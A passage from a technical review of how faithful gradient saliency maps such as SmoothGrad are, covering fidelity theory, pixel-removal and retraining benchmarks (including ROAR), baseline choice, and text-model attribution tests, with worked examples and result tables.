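They prove that the error is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input features and Λ depends on the network's weights. This is only an upper limit, so the error need not grow with the noise. In a linear model, for example, it is zero at every noise level. The limit also requires a network whose gradient changes gradually, which a ReLU's does not. However small the noise, an input close enough to the right of a ReLU's kink has a plain gradient of 1 but a smoothed gradient of about ½.

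The experiments are better evidence. Ye and Farnia trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and in both cases the distance from the plain gradient rose steadily with the noise level.

In return, smoothing made the maps more stable from one network to another. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same pictures. With 15% noise, structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, rose from 0.163 to 0.227. The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map doubled from 0.061 to 0.122 (1 would be a complete match), so even the smoothed maps mostly highlighted different pixels.

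The two networks compute different functions, so their faithful maps may well differ, and agreement between their maps does not show that either map is faithful. Ye and Farnia recommend choosing the noise level according to what the map is for. Someone investigating why a network misclassified an image needs fidelity, while someone using networks to discover patterns in the data may care more about stability.

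### Reconciling the two results

The two definitions treat the same difference in opposite ways. For Gaussian perturbations with the same σ as SmoothGrad's noise, the least-squares formula implies that

INFD(plain gradient) − INFD(SmoothGrad) = σ² ‖plain gradient − SmoothGrad‖².

The distance on the right, between the SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps, is Ye and Farnia's fidelity error for SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad scores worse as the maps get further apart. Infidelity instead counts the square of this distance against the plain gradient.

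The function from the previous section, f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(300x), shows when the plain gradient is more faithful and when SmoothGrad is. At x = 0, the plain gradient is 4, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 gives about 1.03.

| Increase in x | Actual change in output | Plain gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0901 | 0.4 | 0.103 |
| 0.001 | 0.00396 | 0.004 | 0.00103 |

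For the larger step, the plain gradient predicts more than four times the actual change, while SmoothGrad's prediction is about 15% too high. For the smaller step, the plain gradient is almost exact, but SmoothGrad predicts only about a quarter of the change. The two are equally wrong at a step of about 0.006, or three-tenths of one ripple.

The constants in Yeh and colleagues' theorem reflect this. At x = 0, the ratio that defines C₁ is about 0.004 for a step of 0.1, so the theorem applies by a wide margin. The ratio is nearly 1 for a step of 0.001, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee.

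People who look at saliency maps usually care about changes large enough to see. If a classifier's gradient fluctuates over invisible changes, as Smilkov and colleagues found along one path between two nearly identical images, the plain gradient will often predict the effects of visible changes poorly. SmoothGrad may also predict them poorly, because its noise changes each pixel independently, while blanking out a patch changes many pixels together in a fixed direction. The ImageNet results suggest that averaging over the first kind of change reveals little about the second.

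### Explanations as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extend this reasoning to eight explanation methods. They show that each method fits a simple model to the original model around an input, and that the methods differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error. SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input and measures error as the squared distance between the two models' gradients. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the best-fitting one has a gradient equal to the mean of the original model's gradients over the noisy copies. Integrated Gradients also matches gradients, but on copies of the input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) switch features on and off and match the models' outputs instead.

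Han and colleagues then prove that no explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the original model is as simple as the explanation. Suppose the explanation is a linear model, and the best linear model has a worst-case error of d over all possible inputs. Any linear explanation must then be wrong by at least d for some input, and the error will appear in any neighbourhood that includes that input. That input could be far from any realistic image, so the theorem doesn't show that the error matters in practice.

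Their experiments show that the best method can depend on how the features are perturbed. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as its health and economic statistics. They explained 100 of its predictions and then perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. If the ranking is faithful, this should change the prediction very little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The results were similar on a set of home-loan applications, and when they perturbed the highest-ranked features instead.

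This difference arises partly from the distinction between slopes and contributions described in the first section. The methods that did best when features were set to zero estimate how much each feature contributes to the output, while the two that did best under noise estimate slopes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the choice of perturbation can determine which kind of method scores best, but much weaker evidence about whether SmoothGrad is better than the plain gradient.

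To help people choose an explanation method, Han and colleagues propose that when a model is linear, its explanation should recover the model's weights. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass this test, while Integrated Gradients and the methods that switch features off fail because they return each weight times its input. For continuous data, they therefore recommend methods that add noise or use the gradient directly. This criterion assumes that a map should show slopes rather than contributions, which isn't right for every purpose. It also can't distinguish SmoothGrad from the plain gradient, since both recover a linear model's weights exactly.

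*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a model unless we also assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. In the sine example, a SmoothGrad score of 1.03 could come from a straight line or from a function whose slope swings between −2 and 4. Reporting the noise level and the map's infidelity for a stated perturbation would help distinguish the two, because the straight line would have zero infidelity.

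### Whether the grain comes from the model

These results leave open whether the speckle in a plain gradient map reflects the network or is an artifact of the method. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that it reflects the network, because ReLU's sharp kinks produce sharp changes in the function the network learns. They trained otherwise identical networks with softer versions of ReLU, in four setups with ten random starts each, and stopped training at preset accuracy levels to make the comparison fair. Networks with softer activations tended to have less speckled gradient maps.

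This supports the possibility, which Smilkov and colleagues allowed for, that at least some of the speckle is accurate information.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how much an explanation leaves out by its explanation gap, the squared distance between the original model's gradient and the gradient of the smoother model that the explanation implicitly describes, summed over the data. This is close to Ye and Farnia's fidelity error, and the plain gradient again scores zero by definition. In experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the change in a map's expected frequency, which is higher for grainier maps.

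On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency was 0.390 for the plain gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad (both multiplied by 10⁴). This gap of 0.104 was the largest among the seven methods tested. With the softer activation, the plain gradient's expected frequency was already lower, at 0.202, and SmoothGrad reduced it only to 0.196. The gap was also small on two standard ImageNet models, at 0.017 on ResNet-50 and 0.001 on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

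The estimate is a crude measure of faithfulness, because two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different pixels. Shifting or rotating a map doesn't affect the estimate, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. But this means that a plain gradient map shifted to the other side of the image would have a gap of zero, even though it highlighted the wrong pixels. The figures are better evidence of how much detail SmoothGrad removes than of whether the remaining scores are right.

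The amount of detail removed depends on the noise level. In a separate paper on spectral properties, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a procedure for setting a standard noise level and a method for combining maps, SpectralLens. A standard would make maps easier to compare, but the best noise level for predicting changes in output would still depend on how large those changes are.

### Smoothing the model itself

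Another approach is to train the network to have smooth gradients. Yeh and colleagues show that a model's curvature, or how quickly its gradient changes, limits the plain gradient's infidelity. A model with no curvature is linear, so its gradient predicts every change in its output exactly.

Adversarial training is one way to reduce curvature. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. Yeh and colleagues found that the plain gradient's infidelity on MNIST was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. SmoothGrad reduced these figures to 1.88 and 0.35, so it barely helped once adversarial training had smoothed the network.

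However, the fall from 2.42 to 0.36 overstates the benefit, because the optimal map's infidelity also fell, from 0.46 to 0.06. The plain gradient's infidelity was about five times the optimum for the ordinary network and six times for the adversarially trained one. Much of the improvement may have occurred because blanking out squares changed the adversarially trained network's output less.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combine adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's early feature maps. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, with and without the blur, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Adversarial training concentrated the scores on fewer pixels and made the maps more stable when they added noise to the image. But it worsened a measure of how much the map changes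 relative to the model's output. The blur partly reversed this, though the ordinary network still scored best on it for plain gradients on all three datasets.

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, a removal test that fills deleted pixels from their neighbours, and the results were mixed. For plain gradients on Imagenette, the score (higher is better) was 0.13 for both the ordinary and adversarially trained networks and 0.19 with the blur. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with the blur.

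They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from the three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision, the students gave average ratings of 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the added blur. Their average ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. These ratings measure plausibility, since the students could not check what the networks had used.

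The participants also trusted the less accurate networks more. The study used images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the ordinary networks were right about 90% of the time and the other two kinds about 80%. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the blur.

As with training on noisy images, a clean map of the retrained network doesn't explain the network it replaced. NoiseGrad, which Zhou and colleagues analyse in the same way as SmoothGrad, raises a similar problem without retraining. It adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, so its average describes a collection of slightly different networks.

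Yeh and colleagues note that a classifier can make its predictions by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the image, which can make the predictions more robust. If a deployed system averages class scores this way, the blurred model is the one in use. SmoothGrad with the same noise then estimates the plain gradient of the deployed model, and the only error comes from using a limited number of samples.

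## Experiments that remove pixels from the input of an unchanged model

If a saliency map identifies the pixels a model relies on, deleting the top-ranked pixels should lower the class score quickly, and deleting the bottom-ranked ones should hardly affect it. Removal tests check whether this happens. Most use only how the map ranks the pixels, so they can compare maps whose values are in different units.

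### How a removal test works

A typical test on an image classifier goes as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for an image and rank the pixels by score.
2. Replace the first few pixels in the ranking with a baseline value, such as grey.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the score of the original class.
4. Replace more pixels and record the score again, until all the pixels or a fixed share of them are gone.
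5. Plot the class score against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

Researchers then average the result over many images. A small area is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first, because it means the score fell early, while a large area is good when the least relevant pixels are removed first. Some papers report the difference between the two areas, which is zero on average for a random ranking.

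For example, the model f = 6x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ outputs 8 when every feature is 1. With a baseline value of 0, the features contribute 6, 3, 1 and −2. A signed map ranks them in that order, but a map of absolute values ranks x₄ above x₃ because 2 is larger than 1.

| Features removed | Signed map, most relevant first | Signed map, least relevant first | Absolute map, most relevant first | Absolute map, least relevant first |
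|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| 3 | −2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.75 | 7.25 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The signed map does better in both orders, and the gap between its two areas is 6.5, compared with 5.0 for the absolute map. The signed map's least-relevant-first curve rises at first because deleting x₄, which is evidence against the class, raises the score.

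For both maps, the two areas add up to 8. This holds for any ranking of these features because the model sums separate contributions, so the second order provides no new information. In a neural network, features interact, so a map can do well in one order and badly in the other.

### The main versions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an earlier test, known as pixel flipping, in which Bach and colleagues flipped single black or white pixels. For colour photographs, Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their score is the average drop in output over the L steps and the starting point:

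AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0 to L,

where xₖ is the image after k replacements. A larger value is better. In the four-feature example, it is 6.6 for the signed map and 6.0 for the absolute one.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two of the most common measures, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from most to least relevant and takes the area under the curve of the class probability. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. If the canvas matches the values that deletion gives removed pixels, insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant pixels first, in reverse order, so the area is the same.

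Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacements for the two measures, though. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because sharp edges on a plain canvas can mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for instance, may look like a balloon.

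Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion, since removing a few well-chosen pixels can make the score drop sharply, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary information. It treats deletion as the better measure because deletion starts much closer to the real image than insertion does.

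*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports results on 100 ImageNet images that fit this pattern. RISE, which combines large random masks into a smooth map, scored 0.50 on insertion, compared with 0.27 for Integrated Gradients. On deletion, where lower is better, Integrated Gradients did better, with 0.029 to RISE's 0.044.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, so larger is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so smaller is better. The paper averages comprehensiveness over removing 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, and sufficiency over keeping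 the same percentages. In the four-feature example, with the class score in place of confidence, removing x₁ gives a comprehensiveness of 6, and keeping only x₁ gives a sufficiency of 2.

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, and faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Both measures delete sets of pixels and correlate the sum of the deleted pixels' scores with the change in output (Brocki and Chung, 2023, *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*). Sensitivity-n does this separately for each set size, n. In the four-feature example, the signed map has a correlation of 1 for every n below 4. When one feature is deleted at a time, the absolute map has a correlation of 0.83, because its positive score for x₄ implies that deleting x₄ lowers the output, when deleting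 it raises the output.

### How SmoothGrad scores

SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest in a test on CT scans. In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a patient had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out. The network was right on 99.4% of 4,144 test slices. The researchers then removed pixels in steps of 2.5%, either least relevant first or most relevant first, and measured accuracy at each step. The score is the area between the two accuracy curves, which can be at most 1.

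| Method | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white references | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When pixels were ranked by absolute score, SmoothGrad did clearly better than the plain gradient and about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. The scans are greyscale, so each pixel has a single score, and squaring the scores doesn't change their ranking by absolute value. The two rankings can therefore differ only because SmoothGrad-Squared adds the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, which made almost no difference on these scans.

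The signs of the pixel scores made a large difference. When pixels were ranked by signed score, the plain gradient did no better than chance, while SmoothGrad kept about half of its faithfulness score. Brocki and colleagues point out that even for a linear model, a gradient must be multiplied by the input before its sign shows whether a feature counts for or against the output. Integrated Gradients includes this multiplication, but its signed map also scored zero. Pixels with negative scores actually supported the correct answer.

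Brocki and Chung ran a similar test on photographs, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and Food101 (pictures of 101 dishes) and a smaller ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They measured the class score instead of accuracy. When they ranked pixels by the size of their saliency scores, SmoothGrad-Squared came first and the plain gradient last on all three datasets. The choice between SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad mattered in this test, with 31.2 for the former and 22.2 for the latter on Food101. Part of this gap could come from how the colour channels are combined, because a sum of squares over the three channels can rank pixels differently from a sum of absolute values.

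The two studies' results are consistent, but Brocki and Chung worked on both, and both studies averaged only 15 noisy copies, tested convolutional networks and used the gap between the two removal orders. In Han and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, SmoothGrad was among the best methods when they perturbed features with noise but not when they set features to zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, note that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, do relatively poorly in removal tests despite their theoretical basis in axioms.

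### Out-of-distribution inputs

A photograph with thousands of greyed-out pixels is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The class score may therefore fall because the input is strange rather than because evidence was lost. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes the two causes as hard to separate.

If the damage depends only on how many pixels are missing, it is the same in both removal orders, and subtracting the area under one order's curve from the area under the other's cancels it out. But the two orders usually remove different patterns of pixels, and a solid grey block may affect a network differently from scattered grey dots.

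Gradient maps can fail on unfamiliar images even before any pixels are removed. Samek and colleagues trained a network on scene photographs from MIT Places and also tested it on scenes from another dataset, SUN397. Plain gradient maps at least initially beat a random ranking on MIT Places, but did worse than random on SUN397. They attribute this to the network being poorly trained in that region of image space, where its gradients mean little.

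One remedy is to include partly masked images in training. Brocki and Chung trained a second version of each network, masking half the training batches with random zeros and small squares of zeros. This needs only one extra network, whereas ROAR retrains the model after removing pixels according to each map. Accuracy dropped slightly, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101. The next table shows the Food101 results for both networks, with 95% margins of error of 1.0 or less.

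| Map | Ordinary network | Network trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| SmoothGrad, absolute | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Plain gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |

(The paper prints the same two figures for the absolute plain gradient with and without multiplication by the input, so one pair may be a copying error.)

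In the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients did better with absolute values than with signed ones, as it had on the medical scans. In the network trained on masked images, all three signed maps scored more than twice as high as any absolute map. When Brocki and Chung removed the pixels with the most negative scores, the class score rose in this network, as in the four-feature example, but fell immediately in the ordinary one. They conclude that the signs had already been informative and that damage from the masking had hidden this.

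SmoothGrad's lead over the plain gradient also shrank. Among signed maps, SmoothGrad scored 30.3 and the plain gradient 8.7 in the ordinary network, compared with 69.4 and 66.0 in the network trained on masked images. If masking artifacts lowered the plain gradient's score in the ordinary network, much of SmoothGrad's apparent advantage came from the test. But training on masked images may also have smoothed the network's gradients, leaving less for SmoothGrad to average away, as Yeh and colleagues found for adversarially trained networks. This experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

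On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, signed SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients still held the top two places after the models were trained on masked images. Plain gradient times input scored 45.6 on ImageNet and 47.0 on CIFAR-10, against 61.8 and 59.6 for Integrated Gradients.

Masked training also doesn't make the test images entirely familiar. The training masks are random, while the test masks depend on a saliency map, and Brocki and Chung acknowledge that a network can be robust to random masks without being robust to saliency-based ones.

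Hase and colleagues question the usual objection to out-of-distribution inputs, which is that they make it unclear why a model's confidence fell. They argue that for a given trained model the cause is clear: its confidence fell because the features were replaced. Asking how the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a tester who removes a word by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. The model's output for this token depends on its starting weights and other chance factors in training, so every removal score is measured against an arbitrary number.

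By this argument, a removal test on an ordinary network correctly measures how that network responds to grey pixels. That is useful if, for instance, the camera sometimes produces grey pixels, but the result doesn't by itself show what the network learned to look for.

### The choice of baseline value

Removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which saliency map scores best. If a pixel already has the baseline value, replacing it changes nothing, so it scores as irrelevant however much the model depends on it.

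For example, a model could have the output f = 3(1 − x₁) + x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white, so the output rises as x₁ gets darker or x₂ gets brighter. At the input (0, 1), the output is 4. With a black baseline, removing x₁ has no effect and removing x₂ lowers the output by 1. With a white baseline, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3 and removing x₂ has no effect.

The absolute gradient is (3, 1), so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both rank x₁ first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, 1), which ranks x₂ first. Ranking x₂ first scores better with a black baseline, and ranking x₁ first scores better with a white one. The main weakness of multiplying by the input is that black pixels always get a score of zero. A black baseline can't reveal this, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing.

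Different papers use different baselines, which makes their scores hard to compare. Samek and colleagues used random values, and Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Brocki and Chung set pixels to zero after rescaling the images, so zero corresponded to the average colour for Food101 but to mid-grey for the other two datasets.

In the study of medical scans, Brocki and colleagues chose the baseline according to the correct answer. They painted pixels black in scans with a contrast agent and white in scans without one, so that a removed pixel carried no information about the agent. But a contrast agent makes blood vessels brighter, so white pixels may look like evidence that the agent is present. If so, the test measures both how much evidence each map's top pixels contained and how easily painting over them pushes the network towards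 the wrong answer.

This choice may also have affected how Integrated Gradients scored. With a black reference image, the method gives black pixels a score of zero, but in the scans without a contrast agent, the test removed pixels by painting them white. Adding a white reference raised the method's absolute score from 0.42 to 0.57.

### Redundant features

Deleting one of two features that carry the same information may barely change the output, because the model can rely on the other. One example is the function f = 4·max(x₁, x₂) + x₃. Suppose that x₁ and x₃ are 1, x₂ is very slightly below 1, and deleting a feature sets it to a baseline of 0. The original output is 5. Deleting x₁ or x₂ alone leaves it almost unchanged, but deleting both lowers it to 1.

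The plain gradient is (4, 0, 1), because only the larger of the first two features affects the maximum. If the noise is much wider than the gap between x₁ and x₂, each is the larger about half the time, so SmoothGrad gives about (2, 2, 1). The two methods produce these curves:

| Features removed | Plain gradient, most relevant first | SmoothGrad, most relevant first | Plain gradient, least relevant first | SmoothGrad, least relevant first |
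|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

SmoothGrad scores better in most-relevant-first order because it ranks both copies of the information at the top, so both are deleted early. The plain gradient scores better in least-relevant-first order because it assigns x₂ no relevance, and deleting x₂ first does not lower the output. Both maps describe the function reasonably, since x₂ is unnecessary at this input but the function would depend on it if x₁ were gone.

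Photographs contain a lot of redundant information, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and an object usually has several recognisable parts. A test that removes pixels in only one order can therefore favour maps that divide credit among duplicates in a particular way. Testing both orders shows this difference, but subtracting the area under one curve from the area under the other hides it.

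### Tests on text and language models

Removing words raises the same problems in a clearer form, because there is no natural equivalent of a grey pixel. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from the input of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to classify text:

- block the model from attending to the word
- replace it with the mask token
- cut it out and close the gap
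- set its internal representation to zero
- average the model's predictions over plausible substitutes

They treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was less out-of-distribution. Blocking attention and using the mask token did best. For BERT on film-review sentences, zeroing the representation lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Averaging over plausible substitutes was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. That result shows a limit of using accuracy as the measure, since replacing "great" with "dull" leaves a natural sentence but can lower accuracy by reversing the sentiment.

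Hase and colleagues also trained BERT on texts with most of their words removed, using four of the methods but not averaging, which required too much computation. This reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the four methods. The training also changed the removal scores. Comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, fell from 55.8 to 31.6 for a simple search that tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. They suggest that words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the altered text is unfamiliar to the model.

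The ranking of explanation methods can change too. Anchors is a method that looks for a small set of words that nearly determines the model's prediction. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better). With the model trained on shortened texts, LIME did better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. The experiments did not include SmoothGrad. They did include the plain gradient, which did much worse than the other methods.

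For language models that generate text, some researchers replace fixed cut-offs with random removal, in which each word's score sets its chance of staying. A word with a score of 0.9 stays 90% of the time. Soft-NS keeps words this way and measures how close the model's next-word probabilities remain to the originals. Its counterpart, Soft-NC, gives high-scoring words a high chance of removal instead.

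Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that maps do better on these measures when their scores are high overall. On film reviews, with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while the plain gradient kept 21 words and had a Soft-NS of 0.087. The random map appeared more faithful because it kept more of the text.

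Suppose four words have scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so that two words stay on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The words rank in the same order, but only 1.32 stay on average. Any method that squares its scores, as SmoothGrad-Squared does, could therefore score lower on Soft-NS just because fewer words stay. Tests that remove a fixed number of features avoid this problem.

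Huang and Chan's correction raises every score in a map to the same power, chosen so that each map keeps the same share of the words on average. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. A map and its square then get identical results, because the correction raises them to different powers that produce the same scores.

After the correction, random scores ranked last on the film reviews for both Llama and a second model, Mistral, in the test that keeps high-scoring words. In the test that removes those words, random scores still beat the plain gradient for one of the two models, on average over five datasets. Huang and Chan didn't include SmoothGrad in the comparison.

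## Experiments that remove pixels and retrain the model

When an ordinary removal test greys out pixels and accuracy falls, the cause may be that the pixels held evidence the model used, or that the altered images differ from those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by training a new network on the altered images before measuring accuracy. They called the test ROAR, for Remove and Retrain, and ordinary SmoothGrad did badly on it.

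### How ROAR works

The test has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and use it to make a saliency map for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the top-ranked ones, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
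4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Train and test five times and average the results, then repeat the whole procedure with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels removed.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better map, because the pixels it marked held information that the new network couldn't recover from the rest of the image. The same grey value replaces the removed pixels throughout training, so the new network can learn to ignore it.

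Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species. They evaluated 18 estimators, built from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used each method alone, squared, and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, computing its map on 15 noisy copies of the image for each combination. They also ran a companion test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the others. Together, the two tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks, five for each altered dataset.

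Two controls ranked pixels without using the network. One ranked them at random, and the other used a Sobel filter, which highlights edges in the image. A map that reflects what the network learned should do better than both.

The random control also shows why retraining matters. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet images. With a random 90% of the pixels greyed out, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points lost, so most of the original drop did not come from missing information.

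### A check with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data. Each example has 16 features, given by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

and its label depends only on whether z is positive. The values z, η and ε are random for each example, while a and d are fixed lists of 16 weights. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal z. All 16 contain the disturbance η, typically at about ten times the strength of the signal.

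"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" fitted a linear model and removed features in the correct order of importance, in random order, and in the reverse of the correct order. The reversed order removes the 12 features without signal first. Accuracy under this order fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

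However, a feature that contains no signal can still improve a model's predictions. If x₁ = z/10 + η and x₂ = η, then x₂ alone contains no information about z, but x₁ − x₂ equals z/10 exactly. Similarly, the least-squares model for the 16 features generally gives nonzero weights to the 12 without signal, because they help cancel the disturbance. Deleting them therefore makes that model's predictions worse. The retrained model can cancel the disturbance using only the other four features, because they contain signal and disturbance in different proportions. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label, but the original model also used other features.

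### SmoothGrad's results

The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, after the top-ranked 50% or 90% of pixels were removed. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 84.54% on Food101 and 66.65% on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | Food101, 50% | Food101, 90% | Birdsnap, 50% | Birdsnap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.80 | 68.37 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 78.91 | 69.58 | 56.30 | 44.33 |
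| Plain gradient | 83.09 | 78.36 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.78 | 80.87 | 64.12 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 77.25 | 75.69 | 55.47 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.97 | 83.14 | 65.33 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 64.83 | 8.34 | 32.98 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 67.40 | 15.69 | 33.24 | 9.23 |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. (Hooker and colleagues say all three did worse than random at every level of removal, but Guided Backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed.) SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient at every level on both datasets and took 15 times as much computation. Even without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked most important, a retrained network could classify food photographs almost as well as with whole images.

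SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than either control. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where removing 90% of the pixels left accuracy at 66.75% for the plain gradient, 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad. These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs.

Smoothing helped one of the base methods, Guided Backpropagation. On Birdsnap, averaging its maps over noisy copies of the image lowered accuracy from 59.76% to 47.71% when 90% of pixels were removed, though removing random pixels lowered it further. Averaging made Integrated Gradients worse, raising accuracy from 60.30% to 64.54%.

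Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, ran a smaller version of ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, with three training runs per setting. They did not test SmoothGrad, and they left out ImageNet because it would have required training too many networks. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients again did poorly, and the main object was still visible after half the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps cover whole regions, did much better.

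### Sign and magnitude

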